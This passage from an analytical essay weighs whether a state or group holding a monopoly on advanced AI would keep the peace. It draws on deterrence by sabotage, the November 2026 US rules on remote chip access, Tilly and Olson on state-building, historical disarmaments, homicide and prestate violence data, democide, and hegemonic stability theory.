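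More recently, Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If so, a monopolist would still have to concede a lot to its rivals. In the example above, a rival whose nuclear weapons guaranteed it at least 0.3 under the monopoly would have nothing to gain by fighting.

These doubts are weaker late in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A bid for monopoly could therefore meet little resistance for years and become most dangerous just before it succeeded.

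A race could also lead to war even if no one set out to prevent a monopoly. Officials can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. If they are right, an American bid for monopoly might create the rival it was meant to defeat.

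### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of attack as a source of stability. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs and go as far as destroying data centers. They have reason to do this because the AI could endanger them whether or not the bidder can control it. If states expect this response, it should deter them from making a bid.

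The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep the arrangement stable, states would build data centers far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they might escalate.

If this works, premise 4 fails for any bid that rivals can see coming. The result would resemble Bull's balance of power more than Hobbes's commonwealth, because several states would restrain one another without a higher authority.

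However, a saboteur has to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether its computers are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Suppose a government recognizes 90% of real bids but also wrongly suspects 10% of ordinary projects. If one large project in twenty is a real bid, about two-thirds of the projects it sabotages will be ordinary ones. Greater openness would reduce these mistakes but would also help a saboteur choose where to strike.

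Sabotage also risks escalation. Nuclear deterrence succeeds as long as nobody carries out the threat, but a state that relies on sabotage may have to carry out its threat repeatedly, because a spoiled training run only delays a project. The victim could retaliate, or it could move its computers underground and spread them over many sites, which would make the next attack more violent. If each act of sabotage had an independent 3% chance of starting a war, twenty acts would carry a total risk of about 46%.

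### A large lead and a merged project

Defenders of a bid for monopoly can reply that a close race is dangerous too, and that a large lead might end the race sooner. Aschenbrenner's plan for an American project relies on such a lead. A rival with no hope of winning might also stop taking risks to catch up.

Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

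A lead long enough for careful safety work may also convince a rival that it will lose the race, which is when fighting looks best to the rival. A large lead is therefore safest if the rival cannot do much damage or has good reason to trust the leader.

Merging projects within one country is easier to defend, because a government can do it without disarming anyone abroad. If the leading American companies became one project, they could pool their safety research and, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests, would probably skip fewer safety precautions. But China would see its rival put its best researchers and most of its chips under one command, and could reasonably take this for a bid for monopoly. A merger would also concentrate power at home, a drawback that the research group Forethought considers in its study of a single Western project.

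### The chip rules of November 2026

Export controls are one way for the United States to keep its lead, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent. These companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could pay to use them in other countries' data centers. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the rule as a way to stop such companies from getting around existing restrictions. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power did not fall under export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

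According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule treats companies from several other countries the same way. It can also apply to chips already in place if a data center later takes on such a customer.

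The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, 750 of them could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but a run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. The rule therefore allows modest projects but makes it much harder to train a frontier model on rented chips.

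The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments could not resolve the matter, The Straits Times reports. China could do some damage by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had only suspended. The suspension was due to expire later that month. But at the summit Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control.

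The dispute has some features of a security dilemma. American officials describe the rule as protection for sensitive technology, but it gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The United States would probably learn less about models that Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips than about models they trained in Malaysia, where exporters now have to ask data centers who their customers are.

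American intentions are also hard for a rival to judge. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If one part of a government can overrule another in this way, a rival has less reason to trust a promise of restraint from either.

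Still, the episode is only weak evidence that a bid for monopoly would provoke an attack. The rule restricts access to American chips but does not stop China from building frontier AI with its own chips. China's response was also mild. Xi hugged Trump at the airport days after the bureau announced the rule. Rendall and colleagues would expect a mild response while superintelligence remains hypothetical.

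## How states came to monopolize force, and whether fewer people died

Even if a bid for monopoly succeeded, the argument would still depend on premise 5, that the winner would keep the peace. Nobody has held an AI monopoly, so the nearest evidence comes from inside countries, where rulers took armed force away from lords, merchants and peasants. Hobbes would expect fewer people to die afterward.

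### War-making and protection

The sociologist Charles Tilly argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European rulers fought wars for their own advantage and built states largely by accident.

1. A great lord wins enough wars to dominate a large territory.
2. To keep fighting, he takes men, food and money from the people who live there.
3. Local lords could stop him from doing this, so he destroys them, weakens them or buys them off.
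4. The tax offices, courts, police and standing army that he builds along the way make him harder to challenge.
5. The social classes that lend him money or help him rule get protection from their own enemies in return.

Tilly admits that his essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as an interpretation of European history than as a test of one. But it describes well how a ruler can depend on people he fears. No king could fight a war without troops brought by some of his lords, who were also his most likely rivals. The US government is in a similar position when it wants AI models from companies that might refuse its orders.

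In England, the Tudors broke up such lords' bands of armed followers, demolished their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by violence, and discouraged their tenants from helping them. They moved more carefully on the Scottish border, where the lords who threatened the Crown also kept out invaders. Elsewhere, rulers offered lords tax exemptions and honorary offices, so that they would lose money if the government fell.

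Tilly compares the way states came to monopolize force to a protection racket. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges people to reduce it, while a legitimate protector shields them from a danger it does not control. By this test, an AI monopolist would be a legitimate protector if it stopped terrorists from making viruses, but closer to a racketeer if it mainly protected people from systems it had built itself.

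The price of protection depends on who owns the protector, a point Tilly takes from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Lane called the protector's profit "tribute". If a prince spends 50 million pounds keeping order and collects 75 million in taxes, his tribute is 25 million. Citizens who owned their government would want both costs and tribute to be low, while a king would keep costs low and tribute high. Managers who owned the government would also want high tribute, but they would let costs rise because those costs include their own wages. An AI consortium that answered only to its staff would resemble a government owned by its managers.

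### Olson's stationary bandit

A selfish ruler may still be better than none. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) began with Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to know why people would prefer a ruler who kept taking their money to bandits who robbed them and moved on.

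He answers that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take more in the long run by taking only part of each year's output, because people then have a reason to work and save. He will also pay for some public services. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, a dollar spent on roads or policing pays for itself as long as it raises national income by at least three dollars.

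Such a ruler still takes as much as he can. If he collects a third of national income in taxes, he stops raising them when one more dollar of revenue would shrink national income by three dollars, because his third of that loss would cancel out the extra dollar. A ruling majority that also earned a third of national income from its own work would lose two dollars to gain that extra dollar, so it would choose a lower tax.

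The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for five years, he gets 50 by taxing the farm and 100 by seizing it. Ignoring interest, taxing brings him more only if he expects to rule for more than ten years. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore behave like a roving bandit, and he cannot credibly promise otherwise, because no court can overrule him.

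An AI monopolist might have the long time horizon that Olson's argument requires, especially if nobody could remove it. But it might not need its subjects. If AI did nearly all the work, keeping people healthy and educated would add little to what the monopolist could collect, so it would lose little by neglecting them. It might still treat them well out of decency or because the law required it, but Olson's argument doesn't rely on either.

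The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader objection in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). Olson treats the ruler roughly as a profit-maximizing business, but Cowen points out that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too. Both ruled for decades, so a short time horizon doesn't explain well why so many people died under them. Olson accepts that autocrats spend heavily on military power and prestige, but a ruler who wants to remake society may also kill people he could have taxed.

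Tilly and Olson both think that subjects gained their rights through bargaining power rather than a ruler's generosity. Tilly writes that rulers granted courts of appeal and representative assemblies when ordinary people vigorously resisted taxes and wars. Olson attributes the English settlement of 1689 to a stalemate in which no group could overpower all the others, so each preferred a parliament and independent judges to more fighting. Under a complete monopoly, nobody would have such bargaining power unless the monopolist still depended on them for something.

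### Four disarmaments

In Japan, the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered a "sword hunt" in 1588, after more than a century of civil war. Farmers had to surrender their swords, spears, bows and guns to local officials. He told them the metal would become nails and bolts for a great statue of the Buddha, and that giving it up would benefit them in this life and the next. Samurai kept their swords, which came to mark them as a ruling class. Many villages also kept guns, often to scare animals away from crops, so the order did more to settle who had the right to bear arms than to remove arms from the countryside.

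In 1626, on the advice of his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII of France ordered the demolition of fortresses that did not guard the frontier. Royal forces tore down the castles of rebel lords, both Protestant and Catholic, and Louis also condemned duelling and private armies. The Protestant port of La Rochelle held out against a siege for over a year. When it surrendered in 1628, only about 5,000 of its roughly 27,000 people remained. Nobles still raised armies during the Fronde, a series of civil wars between 1648 and 1653.

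Governments ended privateering by treaty. A privateer was a private ship that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels. In 1856, after the Crimean War, seven powers declared the practice abolished in the Declaration of Paris. As part of the bargain, Britain accepted limits on seizing goods from neutral ships. Most other seafaring countries later joined. The United States refused because it had a small navy and expected to need privateers in a war with a stronger one. The Confederacy licensed privateers in 1861, but the United States announced in 1898 that it would not use them against Spain.

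The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants. By the 1850s it governed most of India with an army of more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Parliament had supervised the company more and more closely since 1773 and had ended its trading monopoly. In 1857 much of the company's army in Bengal rebelled. After British and loyal Indian troops had largely crushed the rebellion, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. Shareholders continued to receive dividends until 1874. About 10,000 of the company's European soldiers took a discharge after complaining that the government had transferred them without their consent.

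| Case | How long it took | How much fighting it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Sword hunt | 27 years, from the order to the defeat of the last great rival house in 1615 | Little over the weapons, but major wars between lords before and after |
| French fortresses | About 50 years, on Tilly's account | Repeated sieges and a civil war |
| Privateering | Weeks to negotiate, then about 40 years until the main holdout complied | None over the ban |
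| East India Company | 85 years from the first major regulation, then months for the transfer | None over the transfer, but the rebellion that prompted it killed many thousands |

The quick and peaceful steps came when the state was already much stronger than the people it was disarming or had little need of them. Hideyoshi had defeated most rival lords before he took the farmers' swords, and large professional navies had made privateers less important to the great powers. We can therefore learn more from these cases about completing a monopoly than about winning one, which is the harder part of premise 4.

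### What the cases suggest about taking AI from companies

The closest match is the East India Company, a private business with some of the powers of a government. The state that had chartered it took those powers away without fighting the shareholders, but only after decades of regulation and a disaster. A government might come to take over an AI company in the same way. However, a thief can copy an AI model but not a fort or a regiment. The transfer also gave Indians a different foreign ruler rather than a say in their own government, and people outside the United States might feel much the same if Washington took over an American AI company.

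The ban on privateering resembles a treaty that would stop companies from carrying out cyberattacks for governments. The ban removed private fighters from the sea but let every state keep its own navy. That is close to Noah Smith's view that governments must have the final say over weapon-like AI, and far from a worldwide monopoly such as MAGIC. The comparison with AI fails because governments already had navies that could replace the privateers, while private companies build most of the best AI.

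The fortresses in Richelieu's France were large, expensive and easy to find, like data centers. Richelieu kept those that protected the country and demolished those that mainly protected rebels, much as a regulator might leave most computing alone and shut down only dangerous projects. But a lord needed years to rebuild a castle, while a company with a hidden copy of its model might need only some chips to run it again.

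Hideyoshi's order is more like trying to take open-weight models away from the public than like dealing with a few companies. But officials cannot recall downloaded models the way they could collect swords.

All four disarmaments also stopped at a border or left rival states armed. None produced a power with no equal anywhere, so they are weak evidence about how such a power would behave.

### Homicide in Europe

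The best long record of everyday violence comes from European courts and coroners. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, collects about 390 local estimates of homicide rates from before modern statistics, along with national figures for ten countries. The early estimates divide recorded homicides by estimated population. In London in 1278, for instance, royal judges recorded 145 homicides over the previous 25 years, or about six a year. If the city had around 40,000 people, its rate was roughly 15 per 100,000 a year.

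Across Europe, the average fell from 41 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to 11 in the seventeenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. Some regions changed much earlier than others:

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | No estimate | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 32* |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
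| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Homicides per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.

The early figures are rough, but their errors probably don't explain the fall. Courts missed many killings, and in Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial. Courts later became more efficient, so the missing cases would make the decline look smaller than it was. Better medicine could explain some of the fall, because people now survive wounds that would once have killed them. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day after the attack, and modern doctors could save most of those. Medicine might therefore explain a halving of the rate, or a little more. But the European average had already fallen to 3.2 by the eighteenth century, when doctors could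 do little for the wounded.

It is harder to show that the state caused the decline. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people learned to control themselves as rulers monopolized force and trade made people depend on one another. Eisner finds that the timing of the decline fits poorly with the part about rulers. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers. Italian cities had as many as one police officer for every 145 residents, yet their homicide rates stayed high for centuries longer.

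Eisner thinks the decline matches trust in the state better than the state's power to coerce. In northern Europe people increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while in the south a deep divide remained between the authorities and the population. He also considers two other explanations, the spread of Protestantism, which taught people to examine their own conduct, and the fading of the belief that a man had to answer an insult with violence. These explanations overlap, and Eisner says scholars worked most of them out after seeing the data. If he is right about trust, an AI monopolist could have overwhelming power and still fail to bring much peace to people who did not accept its rule.

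### States and societies without them

Eisner's estimates start when Europe already had kings and courts. To compare states with life before them, the psychologist Steven Pinker used skeletons and anthropologists' records in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace* summarizes his main figures. About 15% of prehistoric skeletons showed signs of violent injury. In more recent societies without states, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year, compared with 144 in twentieth-century Germany, despite two world wars. Pinker concluded that Hobbes was right about life without a state. He still defends the comparison in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence* (2022), where he calls it one of the book's most disputed claims.

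Critics have mainly objected to the choice of sites. In 2013, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson reviewed Pinker's list of 21 archaeological sites and concluded that they were unusually violent places. Skeletons with arrowheads in them also attract more attention than those without. According to Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath*, a later collection of about 150 sites suggests that prehistoric hunter-gatherers were somewhat, but not dramatically, more violent than people in the twentieth century. They also had no modern medicine, so the lack of a state may not explain all of this gap.

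What We Owe the Future's *How violent was the pre agricultural world* (2023) notes that the fairly high rate of violent death for the Palaeolithic, the period before farming, comes almost entirely from one cemetery, Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined the remains of its 61 people under a microscope and found more than 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Some had healed before death. Jebel Sahaba was clearly a violent place, but it cannot represent the whole Palaeolithic. Bones also understate violence, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on them.

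The anthropologist Douglas Fry objected to treating every killing as war. In 2013 he and Patrik Söderberg studied 148 deadly attacks in 21 bands of mobile foragers. A lone attacker carried out more than half of them, often in a personal quarrel, and nearly half of the attacks came from a single society. This counts against the idea that early humans were always at war. But Hobbes was also concerned with quarrels between individuals, so deaths from those quarrels matter to his argument as much as deaths in raids.

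The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt made a different objection, described in the Scientific American article *Steven Pinker*. They argued that measuring deaths per 100,000 people makes small groups look more violent than large ones. In a village of 100, one death a year is a rate of 1,000 per 100,000. A country of 80 million would have to lose 800,000 people a year to match it, and large countries rarely send a big enough share of their people to fight for that to happen. After adjusting for population size, Falk and Hildebolt found that people in states and people in societies without states were equally violent on average.

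This is a good objection to claims about human nature, but premise 5 is about safety. Someone deciding where to live would want to know the chance of being killed, which the rate per 100,000 measures. Large states would still be safer even if the only reason were that most of their people never come near a battle. But the benefit might then come from size rather than from the monopoly on force, and most people already live in large states.

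### Violence in the ancient Middle East

*Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) tracks violence in one region before, during and after the rise of its first states. It uses data on 3,539 skeletons from seven modern countries, including Turkey, Iraq and Iran, and counts those with weapon wounds or injuries to the upper part of the skull. A fall usually injures the head lower down, so an injury above the line where a hat would sit is more likely to come from a blow. Of the skeletons, 323 (9.1%) had at least one of these injuries.

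Violence was fairly low among early farmers and peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and weak early states appeared. It fell between about 3300 and 1500 BCE, as states developed written laws, courts and professional armies and as trade expanded. Then it rose again during a period of drought, collapsing states and conquering empires. Baten and colleagues still found a difference between the peak and the calmer centuries after it when they allowed for region, climate, population and new weapons.

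Violence fell over a long period under mature states, which a Hobbesian could find encouraging. But early farmers, who had no state, were less violent than the people of the first cities. Baten and colleagues suggest that groups could avoid one another when few people lived in the region. The worst period came while would-be rulers were competing and none could yet keep order. If that pattern applied to AI, an incomplete monopoly might be more dangerous than either rivalry or a complete monopoly.

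The samples are uneven, with about two-thirds of the skeletons coming from Turkey and only 65 dating from 1550 to 1200 BCE. Baten and colleagues say they cannot tell from their evidence what caused the changes. They also suggest that Mesopotamian states redirected some violence towards foreign enemies, so the decline may partly reflect where people fought and who did the fighting. For comparison, *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in about 11% of skeletons across six European regions, where the farmers also had no states. That figure is too close to 9.1%, and the methods too different, for the gap to mean much.

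### Rare and very large wars

Homicides and skull injuries are useful for measuring common violence, but the largest wars are too rare to measure the same way. Suppose that in one country, 40 people in every 100,000 die violently each year. In another, only 2 do in a typical year, but once a century, on average, a catastrophe kills 5% of the population. The catastrophe adds an average of 50 deaths per 100,000 a year, so the second country is more dangerous, with a total rate of 52. Yet it looks twenty times safer in a typical year, and a historian with 50 years of its records would have a 61% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

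In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied estimated war deaths over two thousand years. They found that a few enormous wars account for so much of the total that the average over any shorter period is likely to be too low. They saw no good evidence that large wars had become less likely. More than 80 years have passed without a world war, but if such wars began at random about once a century, there would be a 45% chance of a gap that long.

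The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), which examined the record of conflict since 1815. He found that states had started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly once they began. Pinker can reply that nuclear weapons, trade and changed attitudes give independent reasons to expect peace. They may, but the peace has not yet lasted long enough to confirm it.

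GiveWell (2015) calculates that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year worldwide, averaged over the twentieth century. That roughly cancels out the fall in European homicide since the Middle Ages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twentieth century, though, because the medieval homicide figures leave out wars and massacres.

### Governments that kill their own people

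Some of the twentieth century's worst killing happened inside states that had an effective monopoly on force. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel called murder by governments "democide" and estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that it killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times the number who died in battle. He later raised the figure to 262 million, partly because he added the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. He also concluded that governments kill more when their power is less limited.

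Other scholars think many of Rummel's totals are too high. He collected published estimates, good and bad, and chose a figure between the highest and the lowest, so one wild estimate could raise the result. He put Soviet killings at about 62 million. The historian Timothy Snyder, using archives that opened after the Soviet collapse, attributed about 6 million deliberate killings to Stalin, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. The figures cover different periods and categories, but that explains only part of the gap. Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's work on Yugoslavia in 2004 and also found serious overestimates. Whether famine deaths count depends on how far they were intended, or at least foreseen and ignored.

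The argument against premise 5 holds even if Rummel's totals are much too high. If the true number were half his first estimate, and the world's population averaged 3 billion in those years, governments would still have murdered about 32 people per 100,000 a year, more than twenty times the European homicide rate in the twentieth century.

Cambodia is a direct test of Hobbes's claim that civil war is worse than any government. Its civil war between 1970 and 1975 killed perhaps 300,000 people. The Khmer Rouge won and took complete control of the country. In less than four years of their rule, about 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died by execution, starvation and disease. Hobbes could answer that subjects owe nothing to a ruler who tries to kill them, but most Cambodians had no means of resisting.

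### How far premise 5 holds

Premise 5 is fairly well supported for everyday violence in many established states, even if coercion was only part of the reason it declined. The record is much worse for rare disasters, and Hobbes's theory can explain only some of them. By common estimates, which Pinker also uses, about 70 million people died in the two world wars and 60 million under Stalin and Mao together. The theory accounts for the wars reasonably well because they took place among states with no common power above them, and a worldwide monopoly on force might have prevented them. Such a monopoly would not have prevented the deaths under Stalin and Mao, who already had the kind of control that Hobbesians expect to keep people safe.

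A worldwide AI monopoly would also remove one of the few things that have stopped such governments, which is military intervention by other states. The Khmer Rouge fell in 1979 because Vietnam invaded Cambodia after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border. Allied armies ended the Nazi killings in 1945. If a single holder of powerful AI turned on the people under its control, there might be no other state able to intervene, and refugees would have nowhere to go outside its reach.

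## Hegemonic stability theory and its evidence

No government has ever held a monopoly on force over the whole world, so nobody can test premise 5 directly at that level. But a few states have been much stronger than the rest, and since the 1970s scholars have argued about whether such a state keeps order among the others. Supporters of hegemonic stability theory think it does, and they call a state a hegemon if it is strong enough to set and enforce rules among other states without governing them.

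### Why a hegemon would pay for order

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued from the Great Depression that a stable world economy needs one country to bear the expense of keeping its market open when nobody else is buying, continuing to lend in a slump, and rescuing banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to by 1929, and the United States, which could, was unwilling.

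Order of this kind is a public good, so countries benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Each would rather leave the cost to others, but a very large country may gain enough to pay anyway. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) notes that large actors also have more reason than small ones to get others to contribute.

The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin developed the idea. Krasner argued in 1976 that a hegemon wants open trade because its industries are ahead of everyone else's, and can reward or punish other countries until they open their markets. Gilpin extended the argument to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a state that wins a great war then writes rules on territory, diplomacy and trade that suit it.

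Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent hegemon provides order alone, and smaller states benefit without contributing. A coercive hegemon makes them contribute, much as a government collects taxes, and may take more than the order is worth to them. Hobbes's sovereign is closer to the coercive hegemon.

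### Sharing the cost

Suppose order costs 10 and is worth 30 to all states combined. A state that receives 40% of the benefit gets 12, so it gains 2 even if it pays the whole cost. If its share fell to 15%, it would get only 4.5 and stop paying, and Kindleberger would expect order to collapse.

Snidal objected that this assumes states cannot act together. Three states that receive 15% each get 13.5 in total. If they split the cost equally, each pays about 3.3 and has a net gain of about 1.2. None of them can safely drop out, because the remaining two would together get only 9, which is less than the cost, and would stop paying too. A fourth state of the same size would make the arrangement less reliable, because any three could then cover the cost, and each state might refuse to pay, hoping the other three would.

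Snidal also concluded that the world could be better off after a hegemon declined. Suppose states could buy more order for another 5, and it would be worth another 12 in total. The state with 40% would get 4.8, so it would refuse to pay. The three states with 15% each would get 5.4 between them, so they would buy it. The world's total gain, after costs, would rise from 20 to 27. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline but thought Snidal had defended the point badly and offered a different model.

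Other critics doubted that the theory fits trade at all. Gowa reviews their challenges in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. One is that free trade isn't a public good, since a country can open its market to one partner and close it to another. A second is that a hegemon may not want free trade, because a very large buyer can push down the price of its imports by taxing them.

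Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, explained why institutions can outlast their founding hegemon. An institution is easier to maintain than to create, so member states may keep it going in conditions under which they could never have founded it. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, thinks institutions alone were not enough, because the main financial institutions were too large and inflexible to deal with crises. In Bailin's account, a group of great powers took over the American role in the mid-1970s, which is roughly what Snidal thought possible.

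### Britain, the Depression and the United States

Britain repealed its tariffs on grain in 1846 and kept its market open until the First World War. Krasner found that world trade became freer as British power grew, up to 1879, and somewhat less free over the next twenty years as it declined. But trade opened again between 1900 and 1913, while British power was still declining. Britain tolerated high American tariffs throughout and did not retaliate when Germany raised its tariffs in 1879. When Barings, a large London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England had to get gold from France and Russia. By 1981, as Keohane noted, some researchers doubted that Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense.

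The years between the wars fit Kindleberger's theory better. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930. When Austria's largest bank collapsed in 1931, Britain lent a little and was soon in trouble itself. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933. However, many economists put much of the blame on the gold standard, which kept governments from expanding credit in a slump. The United States also had by far the largest economy already but did not provide order, so the ability to provide it was not enough.

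After 1945 the United States led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and gave Western Europe about $13 billion in aid. In 1971, with its lead shrinking, it stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The tariff agreement survived, gained members and cut tariffs further, as Keohane would expect. In 2025, though, the United States sharply raised its own tariffs while it was still the world's strongest power, so a hegemon can evidently stop maintaining order before decline forces it to.

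Three episodes are too few to confirm a theory, especially one that scholars built largely from two of them. The episodes are also mostly about trade. Britain stayed out of the wars that Prussia fought against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and its power did not prevent the First World War.

### Whether one great power means peace

The Soviet collapse left the United States as the only great power, a situation scholars call unipolarity. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that unipolarity is peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none would try to replace it as leader. In his view, the United States also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among the other strong states, which had good reason to side with it.

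In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but he found that the remaining great power had fought far more often than earlier ones. He counted in "great-power years", so two great powers over ten years make twenty.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
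| Share of them at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power, per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

Monteiro explains this by the lack of a second great power. During the Cold War, a weak state that one superpower threatened could turn to the other, but after 1989 there was no other superpower to help it. Some weak states, unsure what the United States intended, armed themselves or tested how much it would tolerate, and the United States sometimes responded with force. States with nuclear weapons could deter the United States, which gave other states a reason to want nuclear weapons too.

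The comparison exaggerates the change because the last column covers only the United States, while the middle column averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought less. If Korea counts as 1950–53 and Vietnam as 1965–73, the United States was at war for 13 of the 44 Cold War years, or 30%, and for 13 of the next 22, or 59%. Its share of years at war therefore roughly doubled, rather than nearly quadrupling as the comparison suggests.

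Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro's measure was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He called unipolarity the most peaceful system ever by the usual measures, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one. He conceded that the United States also had to choose to protect important regions, so its power alone did not explain the peace. His evidence came partly from Pinker, and two decades of unipolarity are too short to rule out rare, enormous wars.

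In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) used records up to 2019 and found that American interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. They add that the world as a whole did not necessarily see more conflict. Both can be true because a hegemon can fight often while most people live in peace.

A hegemon can also leave people out of the peace it keeps. Monteiro notes that the United States largely disengaged from Africa after it withdrew from Somalia in 1994. The Rwandan genocide began within weeks, and in 1998 several African states went to war in Congo. Premise 5 therefore requires a holder willing to keep the peace everywhere, even where it has little to gain.

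### How hegemonies begin and end

Keohane observes that hegemonies have usually arisen only after major wars. Britain was on the winning side in 1815, as the United States was in 1945. He assumes that another world war would be too destructive to leave any country in charge of an economy like the present one. This counts against premise 4, since both modern hegemons gained their positions after the kind of conflict they were then supposed to prevent.

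Gilpin thought that hegemonies also tend to end in war. The cost of staying dominant rises, while the skills and weapons that gave the hegemon its lead spread to its rivals. Eventually the hegemon lacks the power to uphold rules that still favor it. A rising state may fight to change the rules, or the hegemon may start a preventive war of the kind Fearon describes. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and Britain gave way to the United States peacefully.

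A short hegemony could therefore be worse than none. Suppose rivalry among equals carries a 1% chance of a great war each year. A hegemon reduces this to 0.2%, but its decline brings a 30% chance of such a war. If the hegemony lasts five years, the risk over the whole period, including the decline, is about 31%, compared with 5% under continued rivalry. The hegemony would have to last about 44 years to be safer than rivalry. An AI hegemon's lead might last only months, unless it could use that time to make the lead permanent.

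### What an AI hegemon would supply

A hegemon in AI could benefit everyone by watching for dangerous projects and warning other governments, paying for safety research, and protecting countries against attacks that use AI.

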